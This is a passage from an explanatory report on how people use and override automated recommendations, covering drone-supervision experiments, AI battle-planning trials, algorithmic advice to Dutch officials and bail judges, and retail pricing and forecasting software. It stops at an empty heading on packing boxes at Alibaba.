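In the experiment on automation, people supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes it in full, and *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) describes it more briefly. The experiment's designs roughly follow a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978.

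| Level | What the computer does | Design in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Manual |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Passive |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Active |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Super-active |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | |
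| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | |
| 9 | Acts, and decides for itself whether to inform the person | |
| 10 | Acts without any human involvement | |

Engineers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. If the operator stops paying attention, the computer does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

In the manual design, operators saw the schedule as a table. The passive design showed it as a colour-coded timeline. The active design also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested moving a deadline to relieve the operator. The super-active design used the passive design's timeline, without suggestions. Its computer gave up to 30 seconds' notice, then armed and fired each aircraft's weapons on schedule unless the operator cancelled.

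The designs therefore differ in which job they automate as well as in how much they automate. The active design gave advice on the schedule, while the super-active design carried out the schedule and left all changes to the operator. The super-active results thus provide little evidence about what happens when a computer does the planning.

Twelve people took part, three for each design. Nine were serving Air Force officers or members of an officer-training programme. After at least an hour and a half of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, which ran about four times faster than real time. Every session began with a schedule that would meet all its deadlines if nothing unexpected happened. Participants planned by revising it when a new threat appeared, a target was added or an aircraft developed a fault. One session had seven such changes and the other had 13, sometimes two or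 three within a minute.

Operators could also ask to postpone an aircraft's scheduled arrival at a target. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, and one made at the last moment was certain to fail.

### How advice about the schedule made it worse

In the session with few changes, the four groups scored about equally well. Scores were lower in the session with frequent changes, and the active group, the only one that received suggestions, did worst. Cummings and Mitchell write that it scored significantly below all three other groups, but in the fuller account only the gap between the active and super-active groups was significant (p = 0.032), and the overall effect of design was marginal (p = 0.076). With three people per group, one poor operator could account for much of the difference.

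The researchers based their explanation for the low scores partly on how operators handled postponements. Those with the active design requested about 27 each in the busy session, compared with about five in the manual group. The highlighting drew their attention to crowded periods well ahead, and they tried to smooth out the entire schedule while aircraft needed them immediately. They often pursued one postponement until the last possible moment instead of giving up the target and protecting the ones after it. Moving one deadline usually shifted later arrivals too, so following a suggestion could clear one conflict and create another.

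The suggestions were poor guides partly because the computer evaluated each conflict separately. The display also did not show how likely each predicted conflict was. Conflicts predicted in the next five minutes were very likely and those 10 or 15 minutes away much less so, but the program highlighted both the same way. Operators had learned that distant predictions were less reliable, and they took this into account when the workload was light. Under heavy load they treated all the predictions as equally likely, much as the flight-planning program in the San Antonio problem had treated an uncertain forecast as certain.

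This error differs from accepting a bad plan because the operators used the aid's highlighting to decide what needed attention and then made poor changes of their own. The highlighting seems to have led them to keep reconsidering parts of the schedule that they could have left alone, as Bratman and his co-authors expected would happen when the conditions for reopening a plan are too loose.

Mitchell and colleagues caution that this result may be specific to their software, which set no limit on the number of conflicts it highlighted and did not show uncertainty. An aid that flagged only near and probable conflicts might have helped.

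Heavy workload also caused problems unrelated to the suggestions. In the busy session, one overwhelmed operator concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep all four on schedule, didn't notice that one had been circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six targets. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that temporarily neglecting some aircraft is the better strategy, though they illustrate this with only these two sessions.

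### When the computer acts unless someone objects

The super-active group had the best average score in the busy session and the shortest total waiting time. Waiting time included any period when at least one aircraft was not advancing the mission, even if the operator was already dealing with it. The group also had the highest ratings for understanding the current situation, but not for anticipating what would happen next.

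Some of this advantage follows directly from the design. An aircraft that fires automatically doesn't wait for its operator to remember it, and the researchers added waiting time for every missed target. Observers rated operators' understanding partly by how long aircraft circled at targets they had missed or no longer needed to attack, and automatic firing would reduce that time too. (Cummings and Mitchell attribute the ratings to operators' answers to questions during the session. According to the fuller account, the researchers dropped those answers because they conflicted with the observers' ratings.) The automation did free operators to watch the map and revise routes, but these measures can't show how much better they planned as a result.

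Operators sometimes received a message, with a sound alert, telling them not to attack a target after all. Those using the super-active design then had to cancel the firing or take the target off the aircraft's schedule, or the computer would carry out the old plan. They let more cancelled targets be destroyed than operators using the passive or active designs. The researchers describe this as complacency and a possible case of automation bias.

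The evidence for that is thin. Operators in the four groups destroyed eight wrong targets in total, seven of them in the busy session, and the differences between designs were far from significant. The manual group, which had to fire every weapon itself, made the most of these errors. Mitchell and colleagues attribute its errors to high workload and a routine way of scanning the displays. Workload could also explain some of the super-active group's errors, since the message usually came shortly before the scheduled firing. Jovchevski and colleagues would not count an error as automation bias if the operator had no reasonable chance to check.

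The super-active operators also correctly stopped 13 automated actions. In eight cases they did so by removing the target from the schedule, which took more steps than pressing the veto button. Mitchell and colleagues read this as a sign that the operators understood the problem and weren't just reacting to prompts. They suggest that the operators saw revising routes as their own job and firing as the computer's, so they watched the firing less closely. That would explain why the same people could revise a plan well and still let an outdated part of it go ahead.

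Whether this design was the best depends on how much a wrong target counts. The score deducted 45 points for hitting one, the same amount that an average correct target earned, so an operator could make up for destroying a friendly position by hitting one more correct target on time. But Cummings and Mitchell write that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons even if it improves overall performance, and may suit reconnaissance better.

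### Newer trials with AI planners

The software in both experiments is about twenty years old, and recent tools can produce entire plans. In a 2025 trial that Henley describes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the US Air Force gave military planners from the United States, Canada and Britain a set of simulated problems, such as rerouting aircraft to a new base. The planners took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best reached 97%.

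The comparison favoured the machines in several ways. It set the best of several tools against people in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trial, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the planners under stress and given them problems outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the briefing data so its software could read them. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

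Neither account reports how well people could pick out the best tool's few bad plans. If a planner's own plans are viable 48% of the time and her aid's are viable 97% of the time, the formula from the first section implies that she must reject bad plans at more than 35 times the rate at which she rejects good ones to do better than someone who accepts everything. If she worked on familiar problems and her own plans were viable 90% of the time, a ratio of 3.6 would be enough. The formula treats all failures as equally bad, so a bad plan that could kill people might justify far more checking than these ratios suggest.

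A very reliable aid may also make people worse at spotting its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A planner might not know how accurate her tool is. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in an earlier trial in the same Air Force series, one tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%.

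Military training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, so results from MIT students may not apply to military operators. But identifying a target is a single judgement, and the cadets might do no better than the public at revising a schedule for four aircraft.

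Planners may struggle to learn from experience because the results of a plan arrive late and have many causes. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack. Each minute the advisers recommended how many of five aircraft to send to each area, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. Players changed their approach more after bad games than after good ones, but they often blamed the wrong adviser and revised decisions that had little to do with the loss. Everyone played with the advisers, so the experiment can't show whether the advice improved their plans. The results suggest that a commander who loses a battle by following one AI adviser could respond by distrusting a different one.

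## Officials who follow a prediction when it fits a stereotype

The pilots and drone operators in the earlier experiments had little reason to hope that a particular recommendation was right. But officials who make decisions about people may hold beliefs about the groups those people belong to, and many now see a computer's prediction before they decide. A judge may see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, and a tax official may see one for the risk that a claim is fraudulent. If officials accept such predictions more readily when they fit a stereotype, the same error rate will do more harm to the stereotyped group.

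Saar Alon-Barkat of the University of Haifa and Madalina Busuioc of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam looked for this pattern in three experiments in the Netherlands. They also tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert.

### Three experiments about teachers

Participants read a scenario in which they had to decide on the employment of school teachers. They received a prediction of how the teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background, so that a prediction of poor performance only sometimes matched a negative stereotype about an ethnic minority.

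| Participants | Did they follow an algorithm more than a human expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted the stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No significant difference | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No significant difference | Yes, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert |
| 1,345 civil servants | No significant difference | No evidence of it |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether participants deferred more to an algorithm than to a person, and found no evidence that they did. This does not show that participants resisted misleading predictions, since they could have deferred to both equally.

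The scenario also leaves out a common way of being misled, which is failing to look for contrary evidence. The Dutch participants received that evidence along with the prediction, whereas Skitka's students had to look for it. An official working to a deadline may never open the document that would have changed her mind.

The task also had no right answer. The teachers were hypothetical, so there was no later performance to check, and someone who followed the prediction may have had sensible reasons for trusting it over the other evidence. The experiments can therefore show what influenced a decision, but not whether it was a good one.

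The samples were also too small to rule out a modest preference for algorithms. If half the participants saw each label and each person either followed the prediction or did not, an experiment with 605 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points. For the same chance of detection, the difference must be about 9 points with 904 people and 8 points with 1,345. A large preference would probably have shown up in at least one of the three experiments, but a difference of three or four points could easily have gone undetected in all of them.

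Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2022), however, reported that people trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than those of human experts, even after learning that the algorithm did no better than laypeople. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves warn against dismissing automation bias in government. They point out that pilots and doctors have worked with automation for decades, and that officials may come to defer to it more as they get used to it.

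### Prejudice and the weight of advice

One explanation for selective adherence is motivated reasoning. People can reach the conclusion they prefer and still feel objective if they can point to evidence for it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected predictions to serve as such evidence. An official who would never dismiss a teacher for being from a minority might dismiss a minority teacher when a prediction of poor performance seems to justify it.

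Their second experiment fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which people are prejudiced to begin with and treat all advice alike. The difference is easiest to see with Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a teacher is weak after someone has seen the prediction:

odds after the prediction = odds before it × weight of the prediction.

A prediction's weight is how many times more likely it would be if the teacher were weak than if the teacher were good. Suppose an official dismisses any teacher she thinks is at least 80% likely to be weak, and the correct weight for the prediction is 3. If she starts at 50% for a majority teacher and gives the prediction that weight, she moves to 75% and keeps him. If prejudice makes her start at 60% for a minority teacher, she moves to 82% and dismisses him, even though she gives the prediction the same weight.

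A motivated reasoner might start at 50% for both teachers but give the prediction a weight of 4.5 when it concerns the minority teacher. She also ends up at 75% and 82%, and makes the same two decisions. The two officials would look the same in a study that only compares how often people follow advice that fits a stereotype with how often they follow advice that doesn't. An experimenter could tell them apart by asking for a judgement without showing them a prediction, since only the prejudiced official would then rate the minority teacher as more likely to be weak.

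Both officials treat the minority teacher unfairly. The prejudiced official was already biased, and the aid strengthens her bias enough that she acts on it. The motivated reasoner would have treated the two teachers equally without a prediction.

Participants responded in much the same way to a human expert's advice, so neither problem is unique to computers. But an algorithm can spread these problems further, because a government can give the algorithm's predictions to every official in the country, while a consultant advises only a few.

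### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran their third experiment shortly after a scandal over this kind of decision. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. Over several years it wrongly accused more than 25,000 people of fraud, often because of minor errors such as a missing signature, and ordered them to repay up to tens of thousands of euros. Families went bankrupt and broke apart, and some parents killed themselves. About 70% of the victims had a migration background, and about half were single parents. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

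The authority had used an algorithm to choose which claims officials should examine, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials did not learn which factors had produced a high score, and parents who challenged a decision could not get an explanation. An all-or-nothing repayment rule also caused some of the harm. For years, parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole allowance, and the courts upheld the rule.

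Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the scandal as a real case of selective adherence, in which officials seldom overrode negative predictions about minority applicants. But the known facts could also have other explanations. A model that counts foreign nationality against applicants will flag too many immigrants even if officials treat every flagged family alike. To show selective adherence, an investigator would have to check whether, among families with equal scores, officials more often cleared those without a migration background. It is also unclear how much automation bias there was. Officials who did not know why the model had flagged a claim could still have read the parents' documents, but they had less to check the score against than a pilot with working instruments.

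### Why the civil servants may have differed

The civil servants in the third experiment were no more likely to follow advice when it matched the stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made these civil servants more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms. This is plausible, since Dutch newspapers and politicians had focused on the scandal for months. But the explanation is right only if the civil servants applied a lesson about tax officials and fraud scores to a decision about teachers.

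Another serious explanation is that the officials gave socially desirable answers. They had just read about discrimination by other civil servants, so they could probably guess why a researcher was asking about a minority teacher and may have answered as they thought they should. The scandal would have encouraged such answers as well as making officials more aware of discrimination, so the timing of the experiment supports both explanations equally. Officials who had become more aware should also treat people more fairly in ordinary files outside a study, while those who were only managing appearances might not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc have since recommended field experiments and administrative records, partly because these leave less room for socially desirable answers.

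Civil servants may also never have behaved as the citizens did, even before the scandal. They work under rules on equal treatment, and many have experience justifying decisions. The third experiment tested civil servants instead of citizens, and it took place after the scandal had changed the public mood. Without a group of civil servants from before the scandal, or citizens from after it, nobody can separate the effects of these two changes.

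The remaining possibility is that the results differed by chance. Finding an effect in one study and none in the next is not evidence that the two groups differ. That requires a direct test of the difference. If half the civil servants saw each version, the third experiment would probably have detected an effect of 8 points or more, but it could have missed a smaller one. The effect among the citizens may also have been partly luck.

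These explanations can all be partly true, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer the authors' own. It weakens the case that selective adherence is common among officials, because the largest of the three samples, and the only one made up of civil servants, did not show it. VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?*, a summary on the university's website, mentions three experiments and reports selective adherence but omits the civil servants' result.

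Later research has studied other officials but has not repeated the teacher experiment. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that police officers tended to follow an algorithm's recommendations when these matched their own intuition, so professionals can be selective too. But an experienced officer's intuition may contain real knowledge, which makes this finding weaker evidence of bias than one that depends on a stranger's ethnicity.

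### Bail decisions in Kentucky

American courts provide evidence from decisions with real consequences. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what terms. The judge may require money bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to leave jail. Many courts give the judge an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a crime if released.

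Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, so a third of the defendants whom the recommendations would have released stayed in jail.

These figures are strong evidence that judges don't simply do what the computer recommends. They don't establish whether the judges relied on it too little, because there is reason to doubt some of the scores. The Intercept (2020) reported that Kentucky's assessment counted people without a permanent address as high-risk, but a local manager of the Bail Project, a charity, said that her homeless clients did return to court when the organisation helped them. A judge who knew about that help had good reason to depart from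 the score.

The recommendations still had some effect. Judges already had the algorithm's predictions when the state added recommendations in June 2011, and Alex Albright used this change as a natural experiment. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed even where the predictions did not. A judge who reads that a defendant is low-risk and should go free is therefore responding to the recommendation as well as the estimate of risk.

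Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), examined Kentucky judges' decisions. According to The Intercept, it found that judges were more likely to override moderate scores and set cash bail for Black defendants than for white ones. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who has also studied the Kentucky records, told The Intercept that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

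This looks like selective adherence in practice. A label such as "moderate" leaves the judge to decide what it means, and the judge may rely on a stereotype to do so. Child welfare workers seem to treat middling scores similarly. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If officials generally do this, their own beliefs will matter most for the people whom the software places in the middle.

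But court records can't settle the matter, because defendants with the same label may differ in ways that judges can see but researchers can't. A statewide disparity can also widen if judges in mostly white areas become more lenient than judges elsewhere, even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. In her own 2018 analysis, Stevenson found that risk assessment had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for differing regional trends.

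In experiments from 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict what real past defendants had done, and gave only some of them an algorithm's risk score. The scores influenced participants more when they pointed to high risk for Black defendants or low risk for white ones. Because one group made its predictions without a score, Green and Chen could measure what the score added to people's existing beliefs, which a comparison of accepted and rejected advice can't do. Participants with the score also predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone, and they judged both its accuracy and their own poorly. The participants had no training as judges, and no defendant's freedom depended on their answers, so the experiments are better evidence for this bias than for how often it affects court decisions.

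### Which judges improve on the algorithm

None of these studies shows whether judges' overrides make bail decisions better or worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) set out to measure this in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Their data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

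Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair to lenient judges, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or commit crimes. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants. The researchers ask how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 700 with the lowest scores. If the judge's 700 commit less, her overrides improved on the algorithm's choices.

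The obstacle is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The algorithm's 700 would include some people whom the judge kept in jail. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this in three steps:

1. They took all the defendants at or below a given risk score and used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random. Judges therefore see similar defendants but release different shares of them. From the way misconduct changes as judges become more lenient, the researchers estimated how much there would be if a judge released everyone in the group.
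2. They repeated this for many cut-off scores, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate that the judges had.
3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, allowing for sampling error.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% relative to the mean. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

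The result depends on the extrapolation in the first step, since few judges release nearly everyone. Angelova and colleagues obtained similar results with several ways of extrapolating and several definitions of misconduct. The result also depends on what judges are trying to achieve. The law in this city requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge is not supposed to detain a defendant for refusing to admit guilt. If she pursues such a goal anyway, the method counts her decision as a poor prediction, even though it may have been deliberate.

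Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The judges also had similar demographics, politics and experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to aggravating factors that predict more. They also relied more on money bail, which may free a dangerous defendant who can pay and hold a harmless one who can't. The better judges more often ordered treatment for addiction or counselling for mental illness.

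The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases, even though the arrest was almost no evidence of how dangerous those defendants were. There was no detectable change in misconduct. The effect was concentrated among defendants who resembled the typical person arrested for serious violence. This is similar to selective adherence, since a vivid case seems to make judges believe that people of a certain kind are dangerous, and they then reject recommendations to release them.

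In a survey, the weaker judges also gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding on money bail, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. But the judges' overall performance against the algorithm was similar for defendants of different races. This does not rule out stereotyping, because a judge can make too many errors in both groups while erring towards detention in one and release in the other. It does mean that the main finding is evidence of poor overrides in general. Angelova and colleagues call the evidence that stereotypes cause them suggestive.

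Overrides can also reduce racial disparities or improve accuracy, as some researchers have found among child welfare caseworkers who departed from an algorithm's scores. Forbidding all overrides would prevent the harm done by the weaker judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, but it would also keep the best judges from using what they know.

### What accountability does to a judge

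Alon-Barkat and Busuioc thought that officials might be less selective if they expected to have to justify their decisions. People who expect this often look for flaws in their reasoning beforehand. The researchers' conference abstract, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, proposes repeating the teacher experiment with some participants randomly assigned to this kind of accountability. It reports no results, so no experiment of theirs supports the idea yet.

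Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra compliance did not make the recommendations more useful. Voters hear about released defendants who commit crimes but seldom about detained defendants who would have behaved well, so a judge who wants to avoid blame has more reason to fear releasing the wrong person than detaining one.

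A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. Albright suggests that recommendations in Kentucky may have changed decisions by making visible mistakes less damaging to judges. A judge who releases a defendant on the algorithm's recommendation can point to it if the defendant reoffends. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, likewise observe that officials use such aids partly to justify difficult decisions. An official with this motive may follow a recommendation without believing it. Her decision would look like automation bias in the records, although she had weighed the evidence and chosen what was safest for her career.

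The effect of accountability may therefore depend on what officials must account for. If they have to defend their reasoning, they may check more carefully. If they only have to avoid a particular bad outcome, they can follow recommendations that protect them and ignore those that don't.

### From one decision to a longer plan

Most of these studies concern one decision about one person. Unlike the pilots and drone operators, the official does not generate options or revise a schedule, and the aid often supplies only a prediction. Bail decisions come closer to planning when a judge combines release with treatment or other conditions, which the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did more often. Still, evidence that a stereotype affects one choice does not show how it would affect a plan with many steps.

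The effect of a bias could grow over several reviews. Suppose three officials review the file of a wrongly accused family in turn, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the error. About 34% of errors will get past all three. If a stereotype reduces each official's chance to 20%, about 51% will. The gap grows from 10 percentage points after the first review to 17 after the third. This assumes that each official reviews the file independently. If the second and third officials take the first one's approval as a reason not to look, more errors will survive in both groups.

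Having more steps also gives officials more opportunities to change course. Two recent field experiments suggest that officials use predictions in unexpected ways when they plan their own work. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, so that they would direct more effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers revised their beliefs and changed what they did, but they did not shift their effort as intended. Researchers would have missed this if they had measured only whether caseworkers believed the predictions.

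*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment with analysts at Peru's national environmental enforcement agency. Some analysts received lists of cases from managers, and others received lists from an algorithm. The algorithm's lists lowered the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. Suggested completion dates, which the researchers assigned to cases at random, raised it by about 4 points. The algorithm replaced the managers instead of advising them, so the experiment can't measure automation bias or selective adherence. It does show that people's discretion can be worth keeping when the task is to organise a whole workload, whereas the studies of bail find that most judges' discretion does harm.

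In these cases, a bad decision mainly harms someone other than the person who makes it. A stock planner's bad overrides cost her own firm money, but a tax official who wrongly accuses a family may still meet all her office's targets, which makes it harder to say whether her planning has failed. Researchers also know little about whom citizens hold responsible when software contributes to discrimination, a gap that Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues set out to address in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*.

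The people harmed by the errors often struggle to correct them. Dutch parents had to disprove an accusation without knowing what it was based on. A defendant who stays in jail cannot show that he would have come back to court, so the judge who detained him never finds out that she was wrong.

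## Retail and warehouse planners who change the software's plan

Many firms now use software to recommend prices, order quantities or packing instructions, and usually let someone change them. Retailers can estimate what a bad change costs them, such as unsold stock when a shop orders too much or lost sales when it orders too little. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) mentions a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding its stock-planning software more than 80% of the time after a year.

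A firm's accounts record only what happened under the chosen plan, so they can't show whether those experts were wrong. To value an override, a researcher also has to estimate what the original recommendation would have earned. The most reliable way to do this is to choose at random where people may override the software, as some retailers have done.

### Clearance prices at Zara

At the end of each season, the Spanish fashion chain Zara sells off its remaining clothes over ten to twelve weeks. One manager per country decides every week which prices to cut. Before Zara had pricing software, these managers worked out how long the stock of a garment would last at its current rate of sale, and cut the price if it would outlast the clearance. They also liked to bring different garments down to the same price. Under Zara's rules, garments that reached the same price had to be priced together from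 then on, so the manager had fewer prices to set.

The software searches for the prices that bring in the most revenue, which can leave clothes unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. At €50 it would sell 70 and take in €3,500, while at €30 it would sell all 100 and take in €3,000. A manager who chooses €30 to clear the stock gives up €500 in revenue.

Caro and Gallien (2011) tested Zara's clearance-pricing software in Belgian and Irish stores in 2008 and found that it raised clearance revenue by about 6%. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the software's recommendations willingly. But in the clearance for the 2010 fall-winter season, managers accepted only 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4% in countries where a franchise owned them. When they chose a different price, it was usually lower. The median recommendation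 was no price change, while the median decision was a 19.9% cut.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed about 22,000 pricing decisions from that clearance. In both kinds of country, the chance of an override rose by about one percentage point for each extra week the stock would last. Managers therefore tended to accept the software's price when the garment was selling out anyway and to reject it when their old rule called for a cut, which is selective adherence based on a work habit instead of a stereotype.

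Some of the accepted recommendations may have matched what the manager already planned to do. If a garment was selling fast, for example, she may have planned to leave its price alone before the software recommended the same. Nobody recorded what price managers had in mind before they saw the recommendation, so the acceptance rate of 61% is an upper limit on how often the software changed a manager's mind.

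Having more prices to set affected the two groups of managers differently. With each additional price group, managers of Zara's own shops became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers handed the harder problems to the software. Managers of Zara's own shops all worked at headquarters, where they may have felt they had to prove themselves to colleagues. The study can't test this explanation, and the franchise result is only weakly significant. Still, the results suggest that busy people don't always rely on their software and that some return to an old shortcut instead.

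Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen. In 2011 it added a measure of revenue to date as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at full price, which had no significant effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, so that managers could tell whether the current figure was good. Acceptance of the software's recommendations in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own shops.

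Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so this comparison is weaker than an experiment. Managers of Zara's own shops had helped to design the changes and may also have responded to them. If they did, the comparison understates the effect. The rise was concentrated among the franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations. Their acceptance rose by 15.3 points, while acceptance fell by 4.7 points among those who had accepted the most. Unusually high and low figures tend to move towards the average on their own, which could explain part of this pattern.

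Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but the study doesn't isolate how much of the improvement came from following the software or calculate what each override cost. According to the study, managers occasionally knew something useful, such as a local trend or a special day, but it could not separate those overrides from the habitual ones. The evidence that most of the overrides did harm is the 2008 trial and how closely the overrides matched the old rule.

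### Merchants and car parts

An American-style randomised trial, with some shops following the software and others following people, gives a more direct answer.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, describe a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software flagged products that individual shops should stop stocking, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 flagged products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of shops and the merchants in the rest. Because the split was random, a difference in profit could be attributed to the merchants' decisions.

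The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Software that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, whereas a merchant may know which cars are about to need it. For an old part, the sales record already contains most of the relevant information. Merchants may also have worried more about turning away a customer, which they would hear about, than about the cost of keeping an unsold part in stock.

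The difference between growing and older products is better established than the overall loss. In several of Kesavan and Kushwaha's robustness checks, the overall loss was significant only at the 10% level, while the difference between product stages was significant at the 1% level throughout. In most of these checks, merchants gained three to four times as much on a growing product as they lost on a mature one. They still lost money overall because, judging by the same figures, only about one case in ten involved a growing product. A retailer that let merchants override the software only for growing products could keep the gain and avoid most of the loss.

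At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, algorithms price most products, but managers can step in. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of these interventions in two field experiments with around 700,000 products. Some interventions improved the firm's results and others harmed them. The researchers could also predict which ones would do harm, so a firm could block those and still benefit from its managers' knowledge.

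### Adjusting a demand forecast

Many planners change the forecast that a plan is based on. Software predicts next month's demand for a product, a planner raises or lowers the figure, and the company uses the result to decide how much to make or buy. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies and compared both the software's forecasts and the planners' adjusted ones with what customers then bought.

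In three of the four companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve it most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. A planner can add 3% on a hunch, but she needs a reason to make a large change, such as a promotion or the loss of a big customer, and the software may not have that information.

A planner's adjustment makes a forecast more accurate when it is in the right direction and smaller than twice the software's error. For example, if the software forecasts 100 units and customers buy 110, any adjusted forecast above 100 and below 120 is an improvement. A small adjustment in the right direction therefore almost always helps, unless the software was already nearly right. When small adjustments often do harm, planners must be changing forecasts that needed no change or guessing at the direction.

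Planners were also too optimistic. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction. In a 2006 paper, Fildes and colleagues reported that planners used market news far less effectively when they expected it to increase demand than when they expected it to reduce demand.

Planners may also forecast too high to protect themselves. A planner whose manager complains about empty shelves but seldom about full warehouses has a reason to aim high, much as a judge facing an election has a reason to detain defendants. Her figure would then be a poor forecast, but perhaps a sensible order if running out costs the company more than overstocking. Researchers can't tell from records of forecasts and sales whether a planner aimed high for these reasons or was sincerely optimistic.

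Drawing on the same companies, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) concluded in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that planners adjust too often. They asked whether accuracy would suffer if planners made half as many adjustments and spent the time chatting with colleagues. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research by Tan and Staats (2016) in which departures from a prescribed policy helped only if they were small, so the size of an adjustment isn't a reliable guide everywhere.

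### Packing boxes at Alibaba

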